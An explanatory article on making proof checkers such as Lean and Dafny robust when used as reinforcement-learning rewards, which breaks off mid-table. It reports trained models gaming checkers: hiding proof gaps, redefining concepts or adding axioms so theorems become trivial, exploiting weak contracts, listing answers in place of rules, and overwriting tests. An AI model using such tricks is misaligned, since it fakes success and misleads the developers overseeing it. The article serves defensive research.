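# Hardening certificate checkers for use as reinforcement-learning rewards

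## What a checker's acceptance means, and why training puts it under pressure

A certificate is evidence that lets a program check a claim without repeating the search that produced it. This program, called a checker, accepts or rejects the certificate. Mathematicians and engineers use certificates and checkers when finding an answer is much harder than confirming one. For example, a formal proof certifies a theorem, and a solver's log of its reasoning can certify that a set of constraints has no solution. AI developers now also use checkers to train language models. The model writes a proof, the checker accepts or rejects it, and training makes outputs like the accepted ones more likely.

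For example, the number 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is a product of two smaller whole numbers. Finding those numbers takes some trial and error, but anyone who has the pair 83 and 97 can check it by multiplying. The pair is the certificate, and the checker confirms that the two numbers multiply to 8,051 and that both are larger than 1.

Without that last test, the checker accepts 1 and 7,919 as evidence that 7,919 is composite, although 7,919 is prime. This is a false acceptance, meaning that the checker accepts a certificate that does not establish the claim. The claim may still be true, as it is when the checker accepts 1 and 8,051 as evidence that 8,051 is composite. A false rejection is the opposite error, in which the checker rejects a valid certificate. For example, a checker that required the smaller factor first would reject 97 and 83. Machine-learning papers call the two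 errors false positives and false negatives.

### From source file to reward

Lean 4 is a programming language and proof assistant, that is, a system in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check it. When a model submits a Lean proof for reward, the submission passes through these stages:

1. **Source.** The submission arrives as text: a theorem statement and a proof. The proof usually consists of tactics, which are commands that construct pieces of a proof automatically.
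2. **Elaborator.** Lean parses the text, expands abbreviations, and translates the result into a much simpler core language. The elaborator is the part that does this translation.
3. **Proof term.** The elaborator's output is a complete low-level proof object. In Lean's logic a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type.
4. **Kernel.** A small program works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. If the two match under the rules of the logic, the kernel accepts.
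5. **Verdict.** A script outside Lean collects the outcome. In the simplest set-up it looks only at whether the file compiled without errors.
6. **Reward.** The training program turns the verdict into a number, 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.

Lean interleaves these stages. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter explains that Lean handles a file one command at a time, and that each command can change how Lean reads the next one, for instance by adding new syntax. Elaborating a command can also run arbitrary computations, including input and output, so a submitted proof is also a program that runs on the developer's machine.

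The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for an acceptance to mean what it should. Lean's design keeps much of the system out of it. A tactic, however complicated, only produces a term for the kernel to check, so Lean's developers conclude that bugs in tactics do not threaten the system's soundness. The online book *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds a condition that is important for training. The trusted base shrinks to the kernel, operating system and hardware only for proofs that someone exports and checks as data. For proofs that stay inside Lean, users also trust the elaborator and the parser.

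| Part of the path | What a defect there can do | Must it be trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem statement | Make a sound proof establish the wrong claim | Yes |
| Tactics | Produce a bad proof term, which the kernel then rejects | No, as far as the logic goes |
| Parser and elaborator | Change what the statement means, or let a declaration bypass the kernel | Yes, unless a separate program re-checks the exported proof against a trusted statement |
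| Kernel and its logic | Accept a term that proves nothing | Yes |
| Reward script | Take "no errors" to mean "theorem proved" | Yes |
| Operating system and hardware | Corrupt any of the above | Yes |

The reward script is easy to forget because it isn't part of Lean and is often just a few dozen lines long, but it is the last code to handle the verdict before it becomes a reward.

### How a verdict changes a model

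A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. A program writes an answer by sampling from these probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, each sampled answer is a rollout, and its score is the reward. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the common training loop. For one theorem, the training program samples a group of rollouts and runs the checker on each. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, then adjusts the model so that rollouts with above-average rewards become more probable and those with below-average rewards become less probable. If one rollout in eight passes, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted rollout gets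 an adjusted reward of about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight pass, or none does, every adjusted reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem.

Training raises the probability that the checker accepts an answer, regardless of why it accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) points out that this probability doesn't depend on what share of the accepted answers are correct.

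### Honest and malicious proofs

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and recommends different checks for each. An honest attempt is meant to produce a valid proof. The attempt and the tactics it uses may contain mistakes, but it contains no code whose only evident purpose is to circumvent the system. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. This category expressly includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs.

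Training can lead a model to exploit holes in a checker even if the model has no intent to deceive. Training keeps whatever the checker accepts, so a trick that the model found by accident comes back more often in the next round, and after enough rounds the submissions look as they would if someone had searched for holes. The everyday check is therefore the wrong one for rewards. According to the Lean Language Reference, a build that finishes without errors or warnings gives the same assurance as the check marks in a Lean editor. This protects against unfinished proofs and innocent bugs, but it assumes that the people who wrote the imported libraries were honest. For "unaligned AI", as for proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions, the documentation recommends a much heavier procedure with a sandbox and independent checkers.

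People in the field disagree about how much danger remains once developers take such precautions. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, GasStationManager (2025) argued that prover models draw their reward directly from the checker, so with enough exploration they will find any flaw in it, and developers face a constant arms race. Jason Rute replied that the attack surface can be very small if people do things right, with a modest amount of heavily inspected code backed by other type checkers. An earlier review by Srivastava and Aggarwal goes further, as described in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. It holds that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker at all. Recorded exploits by trained models contradict this claim. Rute's is harder to dismiss, but it applies only to a well-built pipeline and doesn't establish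 how good the pipeline has to be.

### A rare hole under repeated selection

A small calculation shows why "very few false acceptances" is a weaker assurance than it sounds. Suppose a policy has two ways of answering. Honest work produces a valid proof 5% of the time, for an average reward of 0.05. An exploit always gets past the checker, for a reward of 1. At the start the odds of the exploit against honest work are 1 to 10,000. Let each update multiply these odds by the exponential of the difference in reward:

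new odds = old odds × exp(1 − 0.05) = old odds × exp(0.95) ≈ old odds × 2.59

The exploit reaches even odds once the updates have multiplied its odds by 10,000. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.21, and 9.21 divided by 0.95 is about 9.7, so this happens at about the tenth update.

| Updates | Rollouts that use the exploit | Rollouts the checker accepts | Rollouts that are valid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
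| 0 | 0.01% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| 8 | 17% | 21% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 57% | 59% | 2.1% |
| 12 | 90% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 15 | 99% | 99% | 0.03% |

A developer who watches only the third column would think the model is learning to prove theorems. Making the exploit rarer helps little, because its odds grow exponentially. Starting odds of 1 to a million delay the crossing by only five updates.

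The calculation makes several assumptions, the most important being that the policy samples the exploit. Rad and colleagues show that in their equations a behaviour that starts with zero probability stays at zero. They are discussing correct answers beyond a model's ability, but the same mathematics applies to exploits. An exploit with a tiny but nonzero probability may take a while to appear. With 256 rollouts per update, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per rollout appears about once every forty updates, and training can't reinforce it until it does.

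The number ten also depends on the update rule, and halving the step size doubles it to twenty. In Rad and colleagues' equation for a two-way choice, a behaviour's log-odds grow in proportion to its current share, so the exploit starts far more slowly. With the same figures and a step size of one, it takes over two thousand units of training time to reach an equal share. The direction is the same in both versions, but the speed should not be read as a forecast.

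A subtler assumption is that honest work counts as one strategy with a fixed success rate. The result changes if the same kind of update is applied to individual answers on a single theorem, because a valid proof then earns the same reward as the exploit. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses the known result that such an update leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged. The exploit would stay at 1 to 500 against valid proofs indefinitely, while both displaced the failed attempts. The exploit gains its advantage across many theorems, because a single exploit may work on all of them, whereas a valid proof of one theorem seldom proves the next.

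Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, holding the checker's error rate fixed and varying how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%. When one wrong answer worked on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, with a wide spread between runs, and a sampled training method closer to common practice raised the share by 66 percentage points. The experiment was small, and Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers. Still, it suggests that soundness bugs in a proof checker are the more harmful kind of error, because one bug may work on many problems. Anyone who can prove a contradiction can prove every statement from it, so a single soundness bug may let a model get a proof accepted for every theorem in the training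 set.

Some evidence suggests that training does not always amplify rare exploits. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with checkers that accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. Phrases that were rare at the start and associated with worse-than-average answers tended to become rarer and did no harm. But the models in those runs were also learning the arithmetic quickly. With a faultless checker, the success rate rose from about 20% to 90%, and an exploit adds little reward when honest answers nearly always pass. It can add much more when a prover is stuck at 5% on hard theorems.

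### Why the two errors are not equally bad

A false rejection withholds a reward that the policy earned. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a checker that rejected correct answers in a common format delayed training but left final performance about the same, because the policy learned to avoid the format. When the training budget is fixed, the delay can lower final performance. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison in which a model scored 51.8 with a rule-based checker's natural false rejections and 54.5 after repairs.

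A false acceptance that the policy can reproduce changes what training teaches. When the checker accepted every answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text followed by an invented output, and the rate of correct answers fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. Accepting every answer containing "Certainly" was less harmful, because a model can open with that word and still work out the answer, but progress stalled at 64%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a task where a model had to cite the reasons behind access-control decisions. The over-accepting checker could not detect unnecessary citations, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. The checker's score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised the true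 score to 0.87.

The relative harm of false acceptances and false rejections depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. For random errors, the evidence is mixed. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which false rejections did more harm, while in Rad and colleagues' coding experiments false acceptances did slightly more harm. But a hole in a proof checker is rarely random, because the same bad input gets through every time.

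False rejections are also easier for a developer to notice than false acceptances. The developer can send rejected proofs to a slower checker, and may investigate if the reward curve stalls. Accepted errors leave no such sign. Moya and colleagues prove that, for a fixed checker with no false rejections, the complete training record has the same distribution whether the accepted answers are all correct or some are errors. A monitor that sees only this record therefore can't tell the two cases apart, even with more data from the same checker. Telling them apart requires outside information about correctness, for example from audits of accepted proofs.

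Developers who must choose between the errors therefore have good reason to fail closed, giving no reward when a check crashes, times out or returns no verdict. But if a checker rejects everything in one area of mathematics, the model learns nothing there. A model may also adapt to false rejections in odd ways. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer in English, one model learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese, and the other padded its answers with repeated English words until the language detector misclassified them.

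## What trained models have got past checkers

In 2025 and 2026, several teams described trained models that passed a formal checker without doing the intended work. The models exploited faults at different points between the statement and the reward, and none of the exploits depended on a kernel bug.

### Incomplete proofs that compiled

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a pair of models, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters, that the company DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. Benchmarks for such provers include miniF2F, which has 488 mostly competition-style problems, and PutnamBench, which has 659 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three of DeepSeek's claimed proofs are invalid, one on miniF2F and two by the 7B model on PutnamBench.

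All three used `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for a theorem to use next and is meant for people still working on a proof. If it stays in the finished text, it leaves a gap, as does `sorry`, the keyword Lean users write in place of a missing proof. Lean normally compiles a file with a gap but prints a warning, so a simple reward script can look for the warning or search the source for `sorry`.

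Before version 4.20, a bug in Lean's front end (the code around the kernel that reads a file and reports the results) could suppress this warning. This happened when the gap coincided with a mismatch in universe levels, the labels Lean attaches to types to avoid logical paradoxes. The file then compiled without warnings or errors, although the theorem had not passed the kernel's ordinary check.

*LeanTree* (2025), which presents a tool for proof search, identifies the two Putnam problems as A4 from 2005 and B4 from 2007. It also connects the bug with an odd result from DeepSeek, whose 7B model beat its 671B model on some problems involving cardinal numbers. Only the smaller model might have learned to exploit the tactic. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited to finished proofs, and nobody has published the training logs that would show when the model began to exploit it.

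Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much the exploit could distort a score. They ran three provers on four benchmarks without further training. They added a command to every proof that compiled to list the axioms behind its theorem, and discarded the proof if the list contained `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean uses to fill a gap. All the discarded proofs came from DeepSeek's 7B model on PutnamBench.

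| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | After the audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Independent sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

Without the audit, quadrupling the number of independent samples seems to solve five more problems. With it, the gain is one.

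The tree search uses Lean's verdict as a reward even though the model no longer changes. It breaks a theorem into subgoals and spends more attempts on branches with high scores, which depend partly on how many of their proofs compiled. The counts don't clearly show that this steers the search toward the exploit, as training can steer a model. The audit removed 41% and 43% of the search's solutions at the two budgets, against 31% and 44% for independent sampling, and each count comes from a single run. The search found more valid proofs and more invalid ones than independent sampling did. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the counts to the search procedure.

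The exploit was also less general than a proof of a contradiction would be. The 7B model produced the suspicious pattern on only one of 200 physics problems, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model didn't know the physics library well enough to write the surrounding code that the exploit needs.

The two accounts of the bug don't quite match. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a file that never produces a properly checked theorem, whereas Vamshi and Yang, using Lean 4.15, found theorems that existed but depended on `sorryAx`. These could be two outcomes of the same flaw. A reward script can cover both by confirming that the compiled file contains the theorem and then auditing its axioms. *LeanTree* instead bans `apply?` by default. This is simple but blocks only one tactic, while an axiom audit catches any theorem that depends on `sorryAx`, whichever tactic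 introduced it.

### A fixed theorem in an editable file

An axiom audit would miss a different group of exploits, which leave no gap in the proof but change the meaning of terms in the theorem. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a technical report from the LongCat team at the Chinese company Meituan, describes how such exploits came to dominate a training run.

The team was training a Lean prover with 560 billion parameters. Around the 80th training step, the share of rollouts that passed surged, and the team investigated. The reward script had compiled each file and confirmed that it still contained the right target theorem, but it let the model edit everything else because honest proofs often need helper lemmas and extra imports. However, the text around a theorem also affects what the theorem means. If a file redefines divisibility so that every number divides every other, a hard theorem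 about divisors can become trivial without any change to its wording.

Meituan's team sorted the exploits it found into nine patterns. Several changed the meaning of the problem by redefining a concept, a constant or a default rule that the theorem relied on. Others added an axiom, or a contradictory premise that applied to the whole file. Some interfered with how Lean processed the file by stopping it before it reached the theorem, altering its syntax, or using declarations exempt from the checks that prevent a proof from relying on itself. The crudest pattern replaced the theorem with a trivial one of the same name.

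To repair the reward, the team wrote a small parser that turns Lean source into a syntax tree, a record of the commands in a file and how they fit together. A script compares the submission's tree with that of the original problem and rejects the submission if it contains one of the cheating patterns. The team then resumed training from step 80 with the new reward. To compare the two runs, it had the hacking model from step 100 and the repaired run's model from step 96 each generate proofs for 1,024 training cases, and added the checks one at a time.

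| Checks applied | Hacking model | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| + target theorem matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| + syntax tree is clean | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The hacking model scored almost perfectly under the old reward, but about 71% of its proofs that passed the first two checks failed the third. Comparing the target theorem removed only four of its proofs, because that check was already part of the reward and the model had learned to satisfy it.

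The fixed model also produced nearly 75% more proofs that passed all three checks than the hacking model did, although both runs started from the same point and had since trained for a similar number of steps. So besides inflating the score, the old reward taught the model to cheat on theorems that it might otherwise have learned to prove.

The repair did not fully remove the problem. Of the fixed model's 702 proofs that passed the first two checks, 203 (about 29%) failed the third. The model may have learned some of this behavior before step 80, or the parser may have rejected some harmless helper code. The published figures are not enough to separate these explanations. The report's abstract refers to eliminating reward hacking, but its analysis uses the more accurate word "mitigated".

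The syntax-tree check is also limited by design because it catches only the forbidden constructions its developers thought to include. It also relies on a separate parser that has to agree with Lean about what every file means, even though files can change Lean's syntax. A stronger approach keeps the trusted definitions where the submission can't change them and compares what Lean compiled with a trusted version of the statement.

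### Valid proofs of weak specifications

Even a perfect comparison of statements does not help if the trusted statement is wrong. Tan (2026) ran into this problem with the programming language Dafny in an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. In Dafny, the programmer gives each function a contract that states what the function may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its result. An automated solver then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract.

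Tan trained a 7B model on 618 programming tasks and tested it on 265 others. The reward was 1 if the model's program compiled and Dafny verified it, and 0.1 if it compiled but Dafny could not verify it. Anticipating some cheating, Tan gave no reward to programs that altered the contract or used Dafny's commands for skipping verification. This rule blocks some of the tricks that Meituan's team encountered.

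The average reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at its best. The thesis's abstract gives this as a rise in verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, which is easy to misread as a success rate. Programs that merely compile earn 0.1, so Dafny must have verified between 53% and 58% of programs at the peak, and at most 2.2% before training.

Tan then read the outputs that the training program had logged at each checkpoint for five test tasks. The model's programs quickly became short and stopped changing between checkpoints. In one task, about packing cowbells, the contract required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its contract included a helper function that computed that area, so the model called it.

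In both cases, Dafny correctly accepted true claims about programs, but the claims were too weak to describe the intended task. Whether calling the helper counts as cheating is debatable, since a human programmer might do the same. But under reinforcement learning, such tasks give full reward for behaviour that teaches the model nothing about verification. Widely used Lean benchmarks also contain defective statements.

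Five tasks are too few to show how much of the 58.1% came from weak contracts. Tan then had a language model rate each task's difficulty, how faithfully its contract captured the intention, and how much of the answer the contract gave away. Filtering on these ratings kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a broader benchmark. Training on them raised the average test reward from 0.003 to 0.247, before it fell to 0.097. Both later figures are well below the earlier 0.581, which suggests that much of the first result came from easy or faulty tasks. But the filter also removed trivial tasks, and the new set drew on other sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exploits.

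The abstract also reports an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1% after filtering, but the two figures appear to come from different models. The 9.7% appears to be the final average reward of the 7B model, which had one attempt per task. The 31.1% is the success rate of a 30B model with up to four attempts and feedback from Dafny after each failure. The 30B model succeeded 5.4% of the time before training, which is the better baseline for judging what training achieved.

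### Lists of answers in place of rules

The weak point in Tan's tasks was the contract, but a check can also be too weak for every task in a training set because it tests only part of what the instructions ask for. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (*LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, 2026) studied puzzles that describe several trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model must find a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "trains with a red car go east".

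An ordinary checker runs the proposed rule on the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, Helff and colleagues also ran each answer on a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed but their colours and other properties unchanged. A list of names fails on the copy, where a real rule still works.

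GPT-5 models and the open model Olmo 3 gave such lists in place of rules. The GPT-4 models and Ministral, which had not been trained on rewards of this kind, never did. For GPT-5-mini, the number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium to high. Shortcuts were also more common on harder puzzles. Across all models, there were 40 on the first ten difficulty levels and 458 on the next ten.

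These comparisons between models are suggestive at best, because the models differ in much more than their training rewards. Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same base model in the same way, except that one was rewarded by the ordinary checker and the other by the stricter version with new names. With the ordinary checker, a gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept growing, while with the stricter one it stayed near zero.

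Some of GPT-5's answers hid the list inside what looked like a rule by naming particular cars. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that training may also push models to conceal an exploit. The evidence doesn't establish that, because the instructions ask for a rule, and a model could arrive at this form just by trying to satisfy both the instructions and the checker. Either way, the form makes the exploit harder for a human reviewer to spot.

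### Whether training creates the exploit

Li and colleagues describe two competing views in the literature. One is that training is robust to a checker's false acceptances and any exploits come from the base model. The other is that training amplifies exploits.

The experiment with the trains supports the second view, since the two copies differed only in their reward. Meituan's restart also supports it, though the model at step 80 may already have known the tricks. The DeepSeek case supports neither view, because there is no comparison run with a repaired checker.

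The two views are also compatible, since a model can inherit a rare trick that training then makes common. Moya and colleagues cite work by Khalifa and colleagues in which reinforcement learning amplified hacking that models had picked up in earlier fine-tuning. A trace of contaminated data was enough to introduce the hacking. Many developers fine-tune a prover on accepted proofs before reinforcement learning begins, so they have reason to apply the strict checks at that stage too. Hardening only the later reward could leave the model with exploits it has already learned.

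In each of these cases, people found the weakness by studying models that had already been trained. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker before training, by feeding it many generated inputs and looking for bad ones that it accepts. It covers checkers for code and structured tool calls, not proof checkers, but the approach should carry over. For example, Meituan's nine patterns would be useful test submissions that any new Lean reward script ought to reject.

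### The layers at fault

The table sorts the cases by the layer that failed. "Process" means the running programs and files around the checker, including the script that reports the verdict.

| Layer | What went unchecked | Exploited by a trained model? | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement or task criterion | Whether the formal requirement captured the task | Yes: Tan's Dafny model, and the models that Helff and colleagues tested | Review and filter statements; test answers on renamed copies of the task |
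| Source-level context | Definitions, assumptions and commands around the theorem | Yes: *LongCat-Flash-Prover* | Compare the compiled theorem and its definitions with a trusted challenge file |
| Front end | Whether a file that compiled contained a complete proof | Yes: DeepSeek-Prover-V2, though only its finished proofs are public | Update Lean; audit axioms; re-check exported proofs |
| Process | Whether the submission could alter the test or the verdict | Yes in coding tasks; not in the proof-checking cases above | Sandbox the build; produce the verdict in a separate process |
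| Kernel | Whether the kernel itself applied the logic correctly | Not in the cases above; known from deliberate bug hunting | Small kernel; several independent checkers |

Direct evidence from training is strongest for the statement and the source-level context. Tan and Meituan's team caught models getting past checkers during training, and Helff and colleagues induced this behavior deliberately. For the front end, a trained model uses the exploit, and it is reasonable to infer that it learned to do so from the reward.

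The process layer needs more caution than the Lean record alone suggests. Helff and colleagues cite earlier reports that models in coding environments overwrote tests, replaced scoring functions or ended a program early to get a passing result. A Lean submission is also a program, so a prover that shares a machine with its reward script has similar opportunities.

The known bugs in the kernel and in native evaluation, in which Lean accepts the result of compiled code as a proof step, were found by people looking for them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known bugs in native evaluation have produced proofs of False (a contradiction). A model might not have needed such bugs so far, because easier exploits were available at other layers. As developers close those, a kernel bug becomes more useful to the policy. It would also be harder to notice, since a proof that exploits one could have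 an unaltered statement, a clean context and an ordinary list of axioms.

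## Choosing a checker with a small trusted kernel

A developer who closes the gaps that trained provers have exploited so far still relies on the kernel. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), a paper on what formal proofs can establish about the safety of programs, gives three ways to handle this: check each certificate again with an independent program, prove the kernel correct, or keep the kernel small enough for people to check by reading it. A small kernel helps with all three, since a short program is also easier to reimplement and to prove correct.

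### Two ways to protect soundness

The de Bruijn criterion for proof assistants is "the possibility of independent checking by a small program", a definition by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that Lawrence Paulson quotes in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022). To meet it, a proof assistant has to save each proof in full, as a low-level object that uses only the rules of the logic. The object may take up several megabytes, but the program that checks it can be small because it only has to confirm that every step follows one of a few rules. Someone who distrusts the proof assistant can write their own checker. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) both meet the criterion.

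The LCF architecture protects soundness without saving proofs. Robin Milner devised it for Edinburgh LCF after proofs in an earlier system had filled the memory of a computer that could address little more than one megabyte. Edinburgh LCF performs each proof step and then discards it, keeping only the resulting theorem. To stop other code from creating theorems without proving them, it makes "theorem" a protected data type in the programming language. Only the kernel's functions can create values of this type, and each implements an axiom or a rule of the logic.

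Proving that A implies A can take two calls in such a system. One rule takes the statement A and returns the theorem "A follows from the assumption A". Another removes the assumption and returns "A implies A". A tactic may call these rules in any order, but it can't produce a theorem any other way unless the kernel or the programming language has a flaw.

If a developer stores the proof behind every reward, they can re-check the whole archive with a repaired kernel or a different checker when someone reports a kernel bug. An LCF system normally leaves no certificate, so a sceptic has to trust its kernel, as Paulson acknowledges. The developer could rerun the original proof script, but that would again put untrusted code in the same process as the kernel. LCF systems can record proofs too, however. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites a formally verified proof checker that Nipkow and Roßkopf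 built for Isabelle, which follows Milner's design.

Paulson thinks that saving proofs is mostly waste. In *Why not just use Lean?* (2026), he points out that Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the massive proof terms are unnecessary once the theorem is established. This argument is reasonable for mathematics, where later results depend only on the theorem. It is weaker for a reward, because the developer may need to recheck whether a particular submission was valid.

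In his 2022 essay, Paulson also considers a contractor who cuts corners in verifying an operating system and hides it by tampering with the proof assistant. He wrote that designing against such threats "smacks of paranoia". That may be fair for most human users, but the precaution is reasonable when the user is a policy in training.

### One proof, checked rule by rule

A very short proof is enough to show what Lean's kernel does. The statement "for every proposition A, A implies A" is written `∀ (A : Prop), A → A`, where `Prop` is the type of all propositions. A proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the premise into a proof of the conclusion. Here the function can simply return its input:

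`fun (A : Prop) (h : A) => h`

The name `h` stands for an assumed proof of A. The kernel works inward through the inputs, finds the type of the body, and then builds the type of the whole term.

| Step | What the kernel does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that `Prop`, the type of the first input, is a type | Records `A : Prop` |
| 2 | Confirms that `A`, the type of the second input, is a type | Records `h : A` |
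| 3 | Looks up the body, `h`, in its records | The body has type `A` |
| 4 | Applies the rule for functions to the input `h` | The inner function has type `A → A` |
| 5 | Applies the same rule to the input `A` | The whole term has type `∀ (A : Prop), A → A` |
| 6 | Compares this type with the stated theorem | They match, so the kernel accepts |

The kernel must also check that the statement is a proposition, which depends on its universe level. `Prop` is universe 0, and `Prop` itself belongs to universe 1. In Carneiro's account of the rules, a "for all" statement with inputs at level *a* and a body at level *b* has level imax(*a*, *b*), which is 0 when *b* is 0 and otherwise the larger of the two. For `A → A`, both levels are 0, so the result is 0. For the full statement, the levels are 1 and 0, so the result is again 0 and the statement is a proposition, even though it quantifies over all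 propositions.

Now suppose a submission offers nearly the same function as a proof that any A implies any B:

`fun (A B : Prop) (h : A) => h`

The term `fun (A B : Prop) (h : A) => h` is well typed, and the kernel infers its type as `∀ (A B : Prop), A → A`. The theorem requires `∀ (A B : Prop), A → B`, so the kernel would have to match `A` with `B`. These are different variables and neither can be simplified, so the comparison fails and the kernel rejects the proof. Some other wrong terms fail before this comparison. If the body were `h h`, which applies `h` to itself, the kernel would fail to infer a type, because only a function can be applied and `h` has type `A`.

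In real proofs, the comparison in step 6 is much harder. Two types can look different and still be equal by computation, so the kernel may have to unfold definitions and evaluate functions to compare them. Carneiro calls the worst-case amount of computation "galactically large". His checker, lean4lean, relies on shortcuts suited to proofs that people write, and he didn't aim for it to handle adversarial inputs.

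Some comparisons would never finish, because Lean's logic contains terms whose simplification never ends, as Abel and Coquand found. lean4lean therefore stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, a limit high enough for all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. A developer who fails closed gives no reward when this happens. The comparison can also fail for types that are equal, so even a correct kernel will sometimes reject a valid proof.

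### What makes a kernel grow

HOL Light, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition, has a kernel of about 500 lines. Lean's kernels are far larger. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) asked on the Lean community's forum how many lines users have to trust. Floris van Doorn gave the estimates for Lean below, but he put a question mark on the figure for the official kernel and warned that some of his information might be wrong.

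| Checker | Written in | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light's kernel | OCaml | 500 lines |
| nanoda | Rust | 6,000 to 8,000 lines, including a pretty printer |
| lean4lean | Lean | 6,000 to 8,000 lines, including a pretty printer |
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | 20,000 lines |

An external checker needs a parser for exported proofs and a pretty printer, which turns internal terms back into readable text, but *Type Checking in Lean 4* counts neither as part of the kernel. Van Doorn also thought that nobody had designed the official kernel to be as small as possible, and that its boundary with the rest of Lean was not sharp. The counts are precise enough to show a gap of more than tenfold between HOL Light and any Lean checker, but not to rank nanoda against lean4lean.

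A large part of the extra code handles inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their values. For example, every natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. From such a list, the kernel derives a recursor, which is a rule for proving facts about all values of the type by induction and for computing with them. In *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*, ammkrn explains that the kernel also supports groups of types that refer to one another, and nested types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel temporarily rewrites a nested type's declaration as a group of mutually dependent types, and each translation needs its own checks. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that a checker can omit this part and still check everything else.

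Fast arithmetic adds code to the kernel. In the pure logic, the number 1,000,000 is a million applications of "successor" to zero. Lean's kernel instead stores whole numbers compactly and has built-in versions of 15 functions such as addition and multiplication. These built-in versions must agree with the definitions in Lean's library. When lean4lean loads the definition of addition, it checks that the definition satisfies the expected equations. Carneiro reports that the official kernel omits these checks, which is technically unsound, although exploiting the omission would require replacing Lean's most basic library. A reward pipeline should therefore never let a submission supply its own version of that library.

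Big-number arithmetic also adds outside code to the trusted computing base. Lean uses the GMP library, and bugs in older versions of GMP can lead to unsound results in rare cases, according to the release notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026). Lean's portable Linux builds included one of those older versions until that release. The release also limits the size of numerals the kernel will compute to 128 megabytes by default, so a short proof can no longer tie up a machine by making the kernel compute an enormous number.

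Caching saves the kernel from comparing the same terms repeatedly, but it can introduce bugs. The official kernel used to group terms it had found equal, so if it had matched *x* with *y* and *y* with *z*, it treated *x* and *z* as equal without comparing them directly. This inference is mathematically valid, but the kernel's direct comparison sometimes fails to recognise equal terms. The kernel could therefore reject an equality and later accept it, depending on what else it had checked. A crafted input exploited this inconsistency to create a recursor whose type disagreed with its computation rule, then used that recursor to prove False. The repaired kernel caches only the exact pairs it has compared.

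### The bug record

Lean 3's kernel had no reported soundness bugs throughout its release history, according to Carneiro. Lean 4 kept the kernel in C++ but extended it, mostly for speed, and he writes that this work introduced some soundness bugs. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, many caused by interactions between features, a problem Lean's designers had hoped to avoid with a smaller kernel.

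In March 2026, a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Some systems got more expert help than others during the search, so the counts can't be used to rank them by reliability. The counts are also a poor guide to how many bugs remained, as became clear the following summer.

| Lean release | What the kernel or runtime failed to check | Who found it |
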